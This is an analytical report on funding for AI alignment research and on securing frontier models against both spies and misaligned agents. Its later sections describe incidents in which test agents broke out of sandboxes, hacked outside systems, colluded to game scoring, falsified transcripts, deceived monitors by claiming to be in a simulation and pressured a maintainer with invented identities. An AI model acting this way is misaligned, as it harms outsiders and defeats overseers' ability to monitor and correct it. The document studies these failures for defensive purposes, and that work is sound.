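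By late August, 129 institutions were taking part, but GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed no active projects or published results. So more than a year after the White House's request, there was a research agenda and a forum but no public sign of funded research. A later version of the agenda added a fourth subject, AI assurance.

AI Forge projects will each receive between $750,000 and $3 million, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026). Funding one project for each of the 15 challenges would therefore cost between about $11 million and $45 million. University researchers will also get access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. This access would remove one of TrojAI's main limits and may be worth more to the researchers than the money.

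DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. The argument is convincing for military certification, but less so for interpretability, which developers already study because it helps them make more reliable products. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, mention a recent Anthropic method that translates a model's internal processing into ordinary language. They think such work still gets too little money, and cite an estimate that the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the national programme that gives researchers computing power. But that figure covers all private AI investment, so it doesn't show how much companies spend on understanding their models.

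Several of the challenges concern a loss of human control. One is to build sandboxes, or closed environments, that can contain an agent whose learned goals differ from its operator's. Another is to design tests that still work when an agent recognises that it is being tested. A third is to find ways to stop or correct an agent while it is running. These challenges address the possibility that the model itself may be the problem, which is unusual for a defence programme.

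Other requirements are mainly military, such as stopping an agent from moving information between classification levels. The military also wants controls that don't slow down a mission. In a laboratory, the safest response to a suspicious agent is often to freeze it until someone can review it, even if that takes a day. A commander under attack can't wait that long, so researchers may concentrate on fast automatic corrections. A frontier developer could use those too, but slower controls that are harder to evade might be better for its most dangerous internal models.

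## Grants from AI safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) moved faster than AI Forge. It opened the Alignment Project, a fund for research on misaligned models, on 30 July 2025 and announced grants to 60 projects less than seven months later.

AISI works more like an ordinary research funder than DARPA or IARPA does. It provides money and its specialists' time. It publishes a broad list of questions, and applicants propose their own ways of answering them. This open approach suits a subject in which nobody yet knows how to score a solution, but it also means there will be no common test for comparing the results of the 60 projects.

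### AISI's three grant schemes

The AI Security Institute's first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, supports research on the dangers of relying on AI in financial markets, healthcare and other essential services. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million for work on problems such as AI misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

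| Scheme | Subject | Total | Each grant | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Reliance on AI in essential services | At most £4 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | Open questions in AI safety and security | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | 25 to 100, if AISI spends it all |
| Alignment Project | Misaligned models | About £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 |

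The Alignment Project is at least three times as large as the other two combined. It also accepts applications from companies, while the Challenge Fund is only for universities and non-profits.

### How AISI chose the 60 projects

The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million. It also offered researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services and the chance of private investment in commercial ideas, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million.

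The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It therefore funded at most 7.5% of all applications and nearly 60% of those it shortlisted. The funded projects are in eight countries.

Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants began with an outline of up to 1,200 words covering the problem, the expected results and the budget. The published timetable gave reviewers one week to judge whether the ideas were relevant, feasible, original and useful, and whether the teams could deliver them. Eight hundred full-length outlines would come to almost a million words, so reviewers may have had little time to be persuaded by an unfamiliar idea.

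Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a specialist, whom AISI calls a research sponsor. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that made the final assessment, which was sensible because someone who has helped write a proposal will probably want it to succeed.

If the £27 million is divided equally, each project gets £450,000. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on their progress. A university can easily wait, but a charity with three employees may struggle to pay salaries in the meantime. AISI will consider paying in advance only in exceptional cases.

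### Two ways to deal with a misaligned model

The fund has two goals, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to. The other is to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

Researchers call the first approach control. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. A second model could review each of the agent's commands and send the suspicious ones to a person. If the agent tried to switch off the security logs, the reviewer could block the command without knowing why the agent had issued it. To test such a defence, one team tries to get harmful commands past it while another tries to improve it.

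Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, recalled in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no developer had control defences when the institute began its work on control, so his colleagues had to simulate them before they could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that check an agent's actions without delaying its work. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so developers have a commercial reason to pay for some of this research. They have less reason to prepare for a future model that is much more capable than its monitors.

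The second approach is alignment in the narrower sense. If it worked, the reviewer in the example would rarely have anything to block. Success is harder to measure, though, because a model hiding harmful aims could behave in tests exactly like a model without them. Irving said his plans covered several approaches to alignment because no single one was very likely to work. A funder in that position has good reason to support many small projects, and to pay for control in case they all fail.

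### Scientist AI, economic incentives and predictable training

AISI has described three of the 60 projects in some detail. In one, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Most language models learn from web pages that mix facts with opinions, lies and bad behaviour. Scientist AI would track where each piece of information came from and how far to trust it. One component would propose hypotheses and another would check them. They would communicate in ordinary language so that people could follow the reasoning, and LawZero would train the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible.

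The design depends on the written exchange matching what the components compute. If the two components learned to pass information through odd word choices, a person reading the exchange could miss it.

Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result, such as auction rules that reward honest bids. They want to find similar rules for AI systems. They will model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and study what changes when its designers can choose what it remembers. For instance, an AI buyer could inspect a trade secret, decide not to buy it and then forget it, which a human buyer can't do.

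The third project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and developers can't easily predict which set the optimiser will find. Some might produce a model that behaves well only in situations like those it was trained on. Silverstein and a colleague developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it on larger models and examine whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

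The AI Security Institute (AISI) had no results to report when it announced the grants in February 2026. Its later page, *The Alignment Project*, gives the number of awards but no findings. Each team has to send AISI a final report, and staff will check whether the team achieved what it promised. The application guidance doesn't require anyone to publish that report, although applicants did have to explain how they would share their findings. Publication matters because other developers can't use research that only the government has seen.

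### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The public backers are AISI itself, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, and the British funding bodies UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). AWS and Anthropic took part from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The rest of the support comes from philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, from investors, and from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.

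OpenAI is the only backer whose cash contribution has been disclosed. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts it at £5.6 million, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists the same grant as $7.5 million. That is about 21% of the £27 million, so the public share is at most 79%. If the total also includes the full £5 million in AWS credits, the public share is at most 61%. It could be much lower in either case, because Microsoft, Anthropic and the philanthropies contributed unknown amounts.

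Neither government announcement gives separate sums for Canada or ARIA. ARIA also runs its own research programmes, including Safeguarded AI and the related Scaling Trust. Safeguarded AI supports specialists in formal verification, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said at the launch of the Alignment Project that she hoped for joint work on mathematically rigorous assurances about AI.

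An international fund makes sense because the benefits of this research cross borders. If a team in Toronto finds a way to detect hidden aims in a model, people in London and Sydney are safer too, whoever paid for the work. Like the five developers in the earlier example, each government would prefer the others to pay, and a joint fund makes it easier to agree on how to split the cost. A joint fund also lets British taxpayers support the best applicants abroad.

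### Does company money affect which research gets done?

OpenAI said its money would not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects and would simply let AISI fund more of them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But AISI tells applicants in its guidance that each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria".

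These statements don't necessarily conflict. AISI wrote the guidance for the 2025 launch, and OpenAI joined as the first awards came out, when the assessment was finished or nearly finished. But Anthropic and AWS were already backers when AISI assessed the applications, and they may have scored some themselves or left all the scoring to AISI.

A company's scores could affect the results even if it had no power to veto its critics. Suppose one team wants to improve a monitor for AI agents, and another wants to prove that no such monitor can be reliable. A developer that sells agents would find the first project more useful and could honestly give it a higher score. Over several rounds, the fund would shift towards work that companies had reason to pay for anyway. AISI could check for this by publishing how the rankings changed when it left out the companies' scores.

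AISI funds grants partly with money from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it also tests. The sums are probably too small to affect the results. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, also helps to administer the OpenAI grant, which puts some distance between AISI and OpenAI. Still, the £5.6 million grant is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding but only a trivial sum for the company.

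Bengio founded LawZero and is on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which is another possible conflict of interest, though not one involving companies. The advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), and a separate panel assessed the full proposals, so his role is not evidence of favouritism. AISI could address any doubt by publishing its rules for advisers whose organisations apply.

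Additionality, meaning how much OpenAI's contribution added to total spending on alignment research, is harder to judge than independence because nobody outside the company can tell how it would otherwise have spent the money. The contribution covers about 12 projects at £450,000 each. If OpenAI would have given the same sum to other outside researchers, the fund only redirected it. If OpenAI would have spent it on its own safety staff, the grant moved work out of the company without adding to the total. The money is all new to alignment research only if OpenAI would have spent it on something else, such as chips.

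The Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Every applicant has a reason to claim this, and the claim can be hard to check. The economists' project has no obvious buyer, but the Stanford project will also test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster. If it does, developers would gladly have paid for that part themselves, and the grant might also help them build more capable models sooner.

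AISI could get better evidence from the 41 shortlisted proposals that it didn't fund. If ten of them went ahead within a year with other money, roughly a quarter of the funded projects might have gone ahead anyway, and additionality would be about 75%. This estimate would probably be somewhat too high, because the funded proposals were presumably stronger and could have found other backers more easily.

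### What happened to the second round

In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) invited researchers on its website to check back. AISI later changed the notice, which now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 but that AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason.

Loss of staff is one plausible explanation. In June Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team, which had run the fund, started a research non-profit with colleagues from another organisation, Timaeus. It was first called Sequent and then Resolution. Irving said he was leaving AISI for family reasons and to return to the San Francisco area. The fund's method of giving each of 101 shortlisted teams a sponsor for four weeks needs many specialists, so it is hard to carry out when experienced researchers are leaving.

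In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said this money was for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants to outside researchers. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. AISI's vacancy list that month showed that its alignment team was still hiring, with an opening for someone to lead its work on the risks from agents.

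The new public money went mainly to the government's own staff and institutions. They have some advantages over outside researchers, including early access to some models and direct contact with ministers. But a government team can study only as many ideas as its members have time for. The Alignment Project brought in mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, some of whom may never have worked on AI safety.

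The closest thing to a replacement came from a philanthropy, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which committed $160 million to Resolution in July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides this into $108 million that is certain and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. A small part of the money is for grants to others. Coefficient's chief executive called it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

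### How the sums compare with private money

The $160 million philanthropic grant to one organisation is worth about £120 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant, more than four times as much as the whole Alignment Project. Another non-profit, FAR.AI, secured more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Its backers include a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

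AI developers work with larger sums. The Alignment Project's £27 million, or about $36 million, is less than half of the $78 million that RAND gave as the cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023. In October 2026 OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits to the AI Biosecurity Lab, a new British organisation that will use AI to detect disease outbreaks and speed up vaccine development. The lab will also receive up to £100 million in credits and other support from Anthropic and £100 million from the state, according to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

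Giving £1 of computing credit costs a company less than giving £1 in cash, unless the company is so short of computing power that it has to turn away paying customers. But even if each pound of credit costs OpenAI only 30p, its gift to the lab will cost £30 million, which is more than the Alignment Project's total.

Credits also tie researchers to the company that provides them. A laboratory that builds its tools around two companies' models will have to start paying for the models or rebuild the tools when the credits run out. This is a bigger concern for the biosecurity lab than for the Alignment Project, because companies may contribute twice as much to the lab as the government does.

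The state has reasons to fund alignment research even with so much philanthropic money available. Philanthropies can change their priorities, and Resolution currently depends on a single funder. Much of the private money is also competing for the same people. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and says the field is short of researchers experienced enough to found new organisations. It plans to hire people who need little training, and acknowledges that this could leave fewer opportunities for those early in their careers. A £450,000 grant could pay a professor and two young researchers for a few years, and might bring new people into the field instead of moving existing researchers between organisations.

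AI companies are also unlikely to do some research, however much they spend. Irving thinks their safety teams concentrate on a narrow range of methods, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers may find something that works outside that range. He used to think that most of the safety research he cared about fitted best inside a company, because companies have the newest models and the most computing power, but he now calls that "a bad take". He has an interest in arguing for independent research, as he was about to start an independent organisation, but OpenAI made a similar argument when it announced its grant. Resolution also wants to be free to criticise, and says "we might need to yell" if its research shows only that alignment is very difficult.

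A grant can't always buy independent researchers access to the models they need to study. Resolution expects developers to withhold their newest models from outside groups with weak security. Developers may also need somebody else's permission to share them. Good security is expensive for a small team. If a suitably protected computer system cost £2 million a year, giving each of the 60 projects its own would cost £120 million a year, more than four times the value of all their grants. A single shared system at AISI would cost far less, but it would be useful only if developers were willing to put their models on it.

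## Why protection against spies does not protect against a misaligned model

Developers would want strong security on a shared AISI system before they put their newest models on it, mostly to guard against thieves. AISI faced a different problem in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing tried to deceive real people on the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents the same month. No spy or criminal directed the models in any of these cases.

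### What defence against spies takes for granted

Most defences against espionage treat the asset as passive. A file of model weights can't act, so the defender only has to watch whoever approaches it. But a running model writes code, sends commands and uses software tools from inside the developer's network, often with nobody checking each step.

Defence against spies also relies on the attacker lacking permission. Passwords, locked rooms and clearances keep out people without authorisation. Even a bribed employee usually has to do something outside the job, such as copying a very large file. But a model that maintains a company's software already has permission to change it. If it adds a hidden flaw, the change appears in the logs as ordinary work by an authorised user.

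The case for state help also assumes that the state knows the attacker better than the company does. This is true of a foreign intelligence service, which has officers, a budget and a record of earlier operations, and whose messages the NSA may have read. No agency has comparable records on a new model. The developer has the weights, the training data and the records of every test, so it knows more about the model than any agency does, though often not enough. Government tests before release don't give agencies the knowledge they lack, because they mostly measure what a model can do when someone asks it to attack.

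Anthropic lists security and alignment as separate goals. Security covers the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models, while alignment covers harm that the models cause by themselves.

### Which kinds of state help carry over

Some measures still work when these assumptions fail. The table compares six kinds of help against both threats.

| State help | Use against a spy | Does it carry over to a misaligned model? | Reason |
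|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Finds debts, false claims and hidden foreign ties | Not at all | A model has no private life to investigate |
| Threat intelligence | Names the attackers and their likely route | Partly | Agencies may know of software flaws that a model could also find, but they have no source on its aims |
| Network isolation | Keeps intruders out and slows copying | Partly | It limits what a model can reach, but people still act on what the model produces |
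| Access limits | Leave fewer people able to steal the weights | Partly | Fewer permissions mean less damage, but a useful model needs some |
| Hardened hardware | Resists tampering and can limit outgoing data | Fully against a model that copies out its own weights, otherwise not at all | A secure chip protects a harmful computation as well as a harmless one |
| Attack exercises | Find weaknesses in the defences | Partly | A model could use some of the same weaknesses, but the exercise doesn't show whether it would |

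Vetting and threat intelligence are the hardest kinds of help for a company to provide for itself, but they are also the least useful against a misaligned model. Isolation and access limits are more useful against one, but a developer can arrange most of both without the state. An intelligence agency could therefore give a developer all the help it is best at giving and leave the risk from a misaligned model almost unchanged.

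Attack exercises would be the easiest to adapt. The state's team could start inside the sandbox, with the model's tools and permissions, and try to get out. The exercises IFP proposed come fairly close to this, because they would test how far someone could get with an insider's login.

### A limit on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can work well against theft but fail against a model's misbehaviour. Suppose a developer lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that run its model, and the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.

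A harmful instruction might take up five kilobytes, or about 800 words. It could be an order that switches off a factory's safety system, or a program change that would let intruders in later. The daily allowance has room for two million messages of that length. To block even one, the developer would have to set the limit below five kilobytes a day. Copying the weights would then take more than half a million years, but the model would be useless.

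Catching a harmful message requires reading what the model sends. A model that sends ten gigabytes of text a day produces about 1.6 billion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so checking one day's output would take more than 13,000 readers. The developer therefore has to give most of the checking to other models, which can also make mistakes.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

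In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, with some of their safeguards switched off. The strongest model was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release.

OpenAI built the sandboxes with more than spies in mind. According to its technical report, the controls were meant to stop uncontrolled network traffic, keep models away from prohibited destinations and show what each model did online. But the company had balanced security against convenience based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service to install software, using login details OpenAI had given them.

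Some agents used the service to reach the internet, where they found login details that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

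Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which neither OpenAI nor the people who wrote the test had intended. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team noticed some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the activity, but they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service had failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to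 act on them.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. By 16 July it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried about the safety of its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff went back to the tests. On 20 July they found that login details their agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that, according to unnamed people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after someone had notified the FBI. The dates are consistent with that account.

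The government's only known role in the incident was to receive a crime report. OpenAI's account of its initial response names METR, Redwood, the security company CrowdStrike and the affected businesses, but no government agency. If an agency had searched its files on foreign hackers to identify the attackers, it would probably have found no match, because the attack came from a test at an American company.

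On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations about harmful or unexpected activity by its models, and that some of the affected websites belonged to governments and public agencies. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites press reports that they included the Department of Commerce, the parent department of CAISI, the American testing centre.

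### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic had spent much of the spring improving its security. In April it temporarily made this the company's main goal and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, partly because its Mythos model had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers and partly because its own staff were using far more autonomous agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those that ran in other companies' test environments.

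After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Irregular, the security company whose staff co-wrote RAND's study of security priorities, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

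In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Such packages are usually tiny compared with a model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped the upload.

Anthropic said its internal security was not a contributing factor in the attacks. The models ran them from separate infrastructure, with no access to the company's sensitive systems, and did not need to break out. Better protection of the stored weights would therefore have made no difference.

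The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not detected the incidents. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

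Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

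The known government role came afterwards, in a letter from Casar (2026), a member of Congress. He complained that Anthropic had refused to release its logs, and said it had not answered when he asked how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. He pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident had gone undetected for about seven months.

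### AISI's 122 runs

Staff at AISI, a government body, gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. They switched off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it too.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

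AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But the sandbox did not protect strangers on the internet, whom the agents could reach through a connection the testers had deliberately left open. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered it soon enough.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving through an anonymity network. Within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. This was much faster than at the two companies, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing to watch the agents as they worked.

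### How much the incidents prove

These agents were misaligned only in a limited sense, because they mostly pursued the tasks they had been given, though they cheated, broke rules and harmed outsiders along the way. In its own cases, Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to escape oversight. METR's findings about OpenAI's agents are more troubling, because those agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own behaviour. Under the agencies' October guidance on AI agents, many such actions would count as control incidents whatever the model's motives.

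The settings were also unusual, since all three organisations had told models to hack, with safeguards off, and many of the tasks were impossible or badly set up. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when it added the software and instructions used in its commercial products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use, and even weaker evidence of what a model that hides long-term aims would do.

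These accounts are better evidence about which defences matter. Nothing in them suggests that staff vetting, or an intelligence report on a foreign service, would have prevented any of the incidents. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered its own case as much a failure of alignment as of security. However, the alarms that ended the activity at OpenAI and AISI came from ordinary security monitoring, which might equally have caught a thief. So the two kinds of protection overlap, and the replies to the argument depend on how much.

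### Does ordinary good security solve most of it?

David Weston, a Microsoft executive responsible for AI agent security, said that basic security practice is still the answer to attacks like the one on Hugging Face, according to Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI and AISI said much the same in their reports. A network that resists human hackers should also resist many AI agents, regardless of who or what sent them.

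This is good advice for the organisations that might be attacked. Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and OpenAI's agents relied partly on login details that people had left in public. Anyone who fixes such problems is safer from criminals and from stray agents. But Weston's point is about agents that come from outside. A company's own model doesn't need to exploit a weak password when it is using permissions the company gave it.

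### Treating the model as an insider

A better reply is that security teams already know how to deal with people who have legitimate access. They give each person only the permissions the job requires, keep records that the person can't alter, and let nobody take a dangerous step alone. RAND's scale requires an insider-threat programme from SL3 upwards, so a developer that reaches SL3 should have some of this in place.

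Several of the measures Anthropic took in the spring work against both spies and misbehaving agents. It reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. Either kind of intruder would be able to reach less and would be easier to notice.

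Some insider measures work better on models than on people. An employer can't read an engineer's thoughts, or put him back in a past situation with different evidence to see what he would do. Anthropic did something close to both with Mythos 5, although models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions. Employment and privacy laws also limit how employers can screen staff, but these laws don't protect models.

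Other measures depend on how people behave. The threat of prison deters many employees, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model. Insider programmes are also designed for a few bad cases among thousands of honest colleagues, who may notice something and report it. But copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to share the same faults. At OpenAI, well over half of the agents that used the message board joined the attack.

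Shared faults also weaken the rule that two people must approve a dangerous step. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes. Two reviewers who make mistakes independently will both miss only 1%. But two copies of the same model may overlook the same changes, in which case the second adds almost nothing. A developer would do better to combine a person with a model, or to use two models with different training.

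A model can also mislead the system that watches it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its incidents, those that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor, like the model, treated this as true. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated, which is a good reason to keep logs where the model can't reach them.

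Insider-threat work therefore applies well to a misaligned model where it limits what someone can do, but poorly where it tries to predict who will betray their employer. Developers can build the limits themselves. The state's special contribution is mostly to prediction, through background investigations and intelligence files.

### Weight security as a precondition for alignment work

The strongest case for protecting weights first is that a developer can't keep a stolen model safe. The thief can run it without safeguards and retrain it to remove good behaviour. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from software and instructions that are not part of the weights, so a model stolen by taking only the weights would have none of that protection.

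A developer also cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, and it moved the remaining copies to restricted storage. If a foreign service had stolen a copy in June, that copy would still be running. As a developer gets better at controlling its own models, a theft would undo more of its safety work.

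This argument shows that weight security is necessary, but not that it is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being stolen and an independent 30% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Making theft impossible would raise this to 70%, while halving the risk of misalignment instead would raise it to 76.5%. Preventing theft would help more if theft were much more likely than misalignment.

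Alignment research doesn't have to wait until the weights are safe, though the word "precondition" can suggest that it does. A method for detecting hidden aims is useful even if one model has already leaked, because developers can apply it to the next. Much of the work the Alignment Project funds, such as the economists' study of incentives, doesn't need access to secret weights. Security matters most when a developer applies these methods to a powerful model and has to be sure that no unprotected copy exists.

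Protection against spies also depends on protection against misaligned models. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests obtained administrator rights over part of the company's research infrastructure and credentials for a system that stores its secrets. OpenAI doesn't say that they took any weights or tried to. But a developer can hardly claim to protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service if its own test agents can gain that kind of access. Anthropic now lists three dangers together: the theft of its weights or other secrets, attempts by its own models to hack their way out, and attacks on its systems by people who misuse its models or other companies' models. A weight-security budget that covers only theft will probably fail to prevent it.

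### Could secure sites contain models too?

The secure data centres that RAND and IFP proposed might contain a dangerous model as well as keep spies out. A site with fixed software, no network connection and one-way links for questions and answers would leave an agent very little to exploit. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. If AISI's agents had been running at such a site, they could not have pressed a stranger to approve malicious code.

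OpenAI's case shows how strict the isolation has to be. Its sandboxes also had no direct internet access, but agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service they needed for ordinary work. Each extra service makes a site more useful but gives a model another possible way out. RAND's designs omit most such services, and as a result have few customers.

The best early use of a government site may therefore be to test dangerous models, without serving any customers. The 2026 incidents happened during tests with safeguards switched off. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run hacking evaluations without internet access by default and to check beforehand that each task has a solution. A state that already had a small secure site could lend it for such tests at little extra cost. The tests would be less realistic, because a simulated internet never exactly matches the real one,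 which is why AISI left the connection open.

Even a perfectly secure site contains a model only as long as the model's work stays inside. A developer that spends billions on training will want to sell what the model produces. If the model writes software with a hidden flaw and a power company installs it, none of the site's barriers have failed, because the developer approved the software's release.

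## What it costs to have an intelligence agency as the funder

A developer that wants the state's best help against spies usually has to get it from an intelligence agency and accept the agency's other duties. The NSA spies on foreign governments, classifies much of its work, answers to political appointees and serves one country. Each of these can make its help less useful for AI security.

### An agency that also breaks into computers

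An NSA team testing an AI developer's defences might find a flaw in server software that a ministry in Beijing also uses. Reporting the flaw would protect the developer, but the NSA would lose a way into the ministry.

American agencies decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless the government has an "overriding interest" in using the flaw. In outline, the process works like this:

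1. An agency that learns of a flaw nobody has made public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw join the discussion. They consider how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying.
3. If they can't agree, a review board decides. It includes civilian departments such as Commerce and Energy, and normally meets once a month.
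4. The government either tells the software's maker or keeps the flaw for its own use, and later reconsiders the flaws it has kept.

Despite the usual preference for disclosure, agencies keep some flaws secret because of non-disclosure agreements or understandings with partners. Amy Gaudion, a law professor who criticised the process in about 2021, wanted Congress to hear more about these flaws. Such agreements could matter for AI, because the June 2026 executive order allows for non-disclosure requirements when developers give agencies early access to a model. If that model finds a flaw in somebody else's software, it isn't clear that the preference for disclosure applies.

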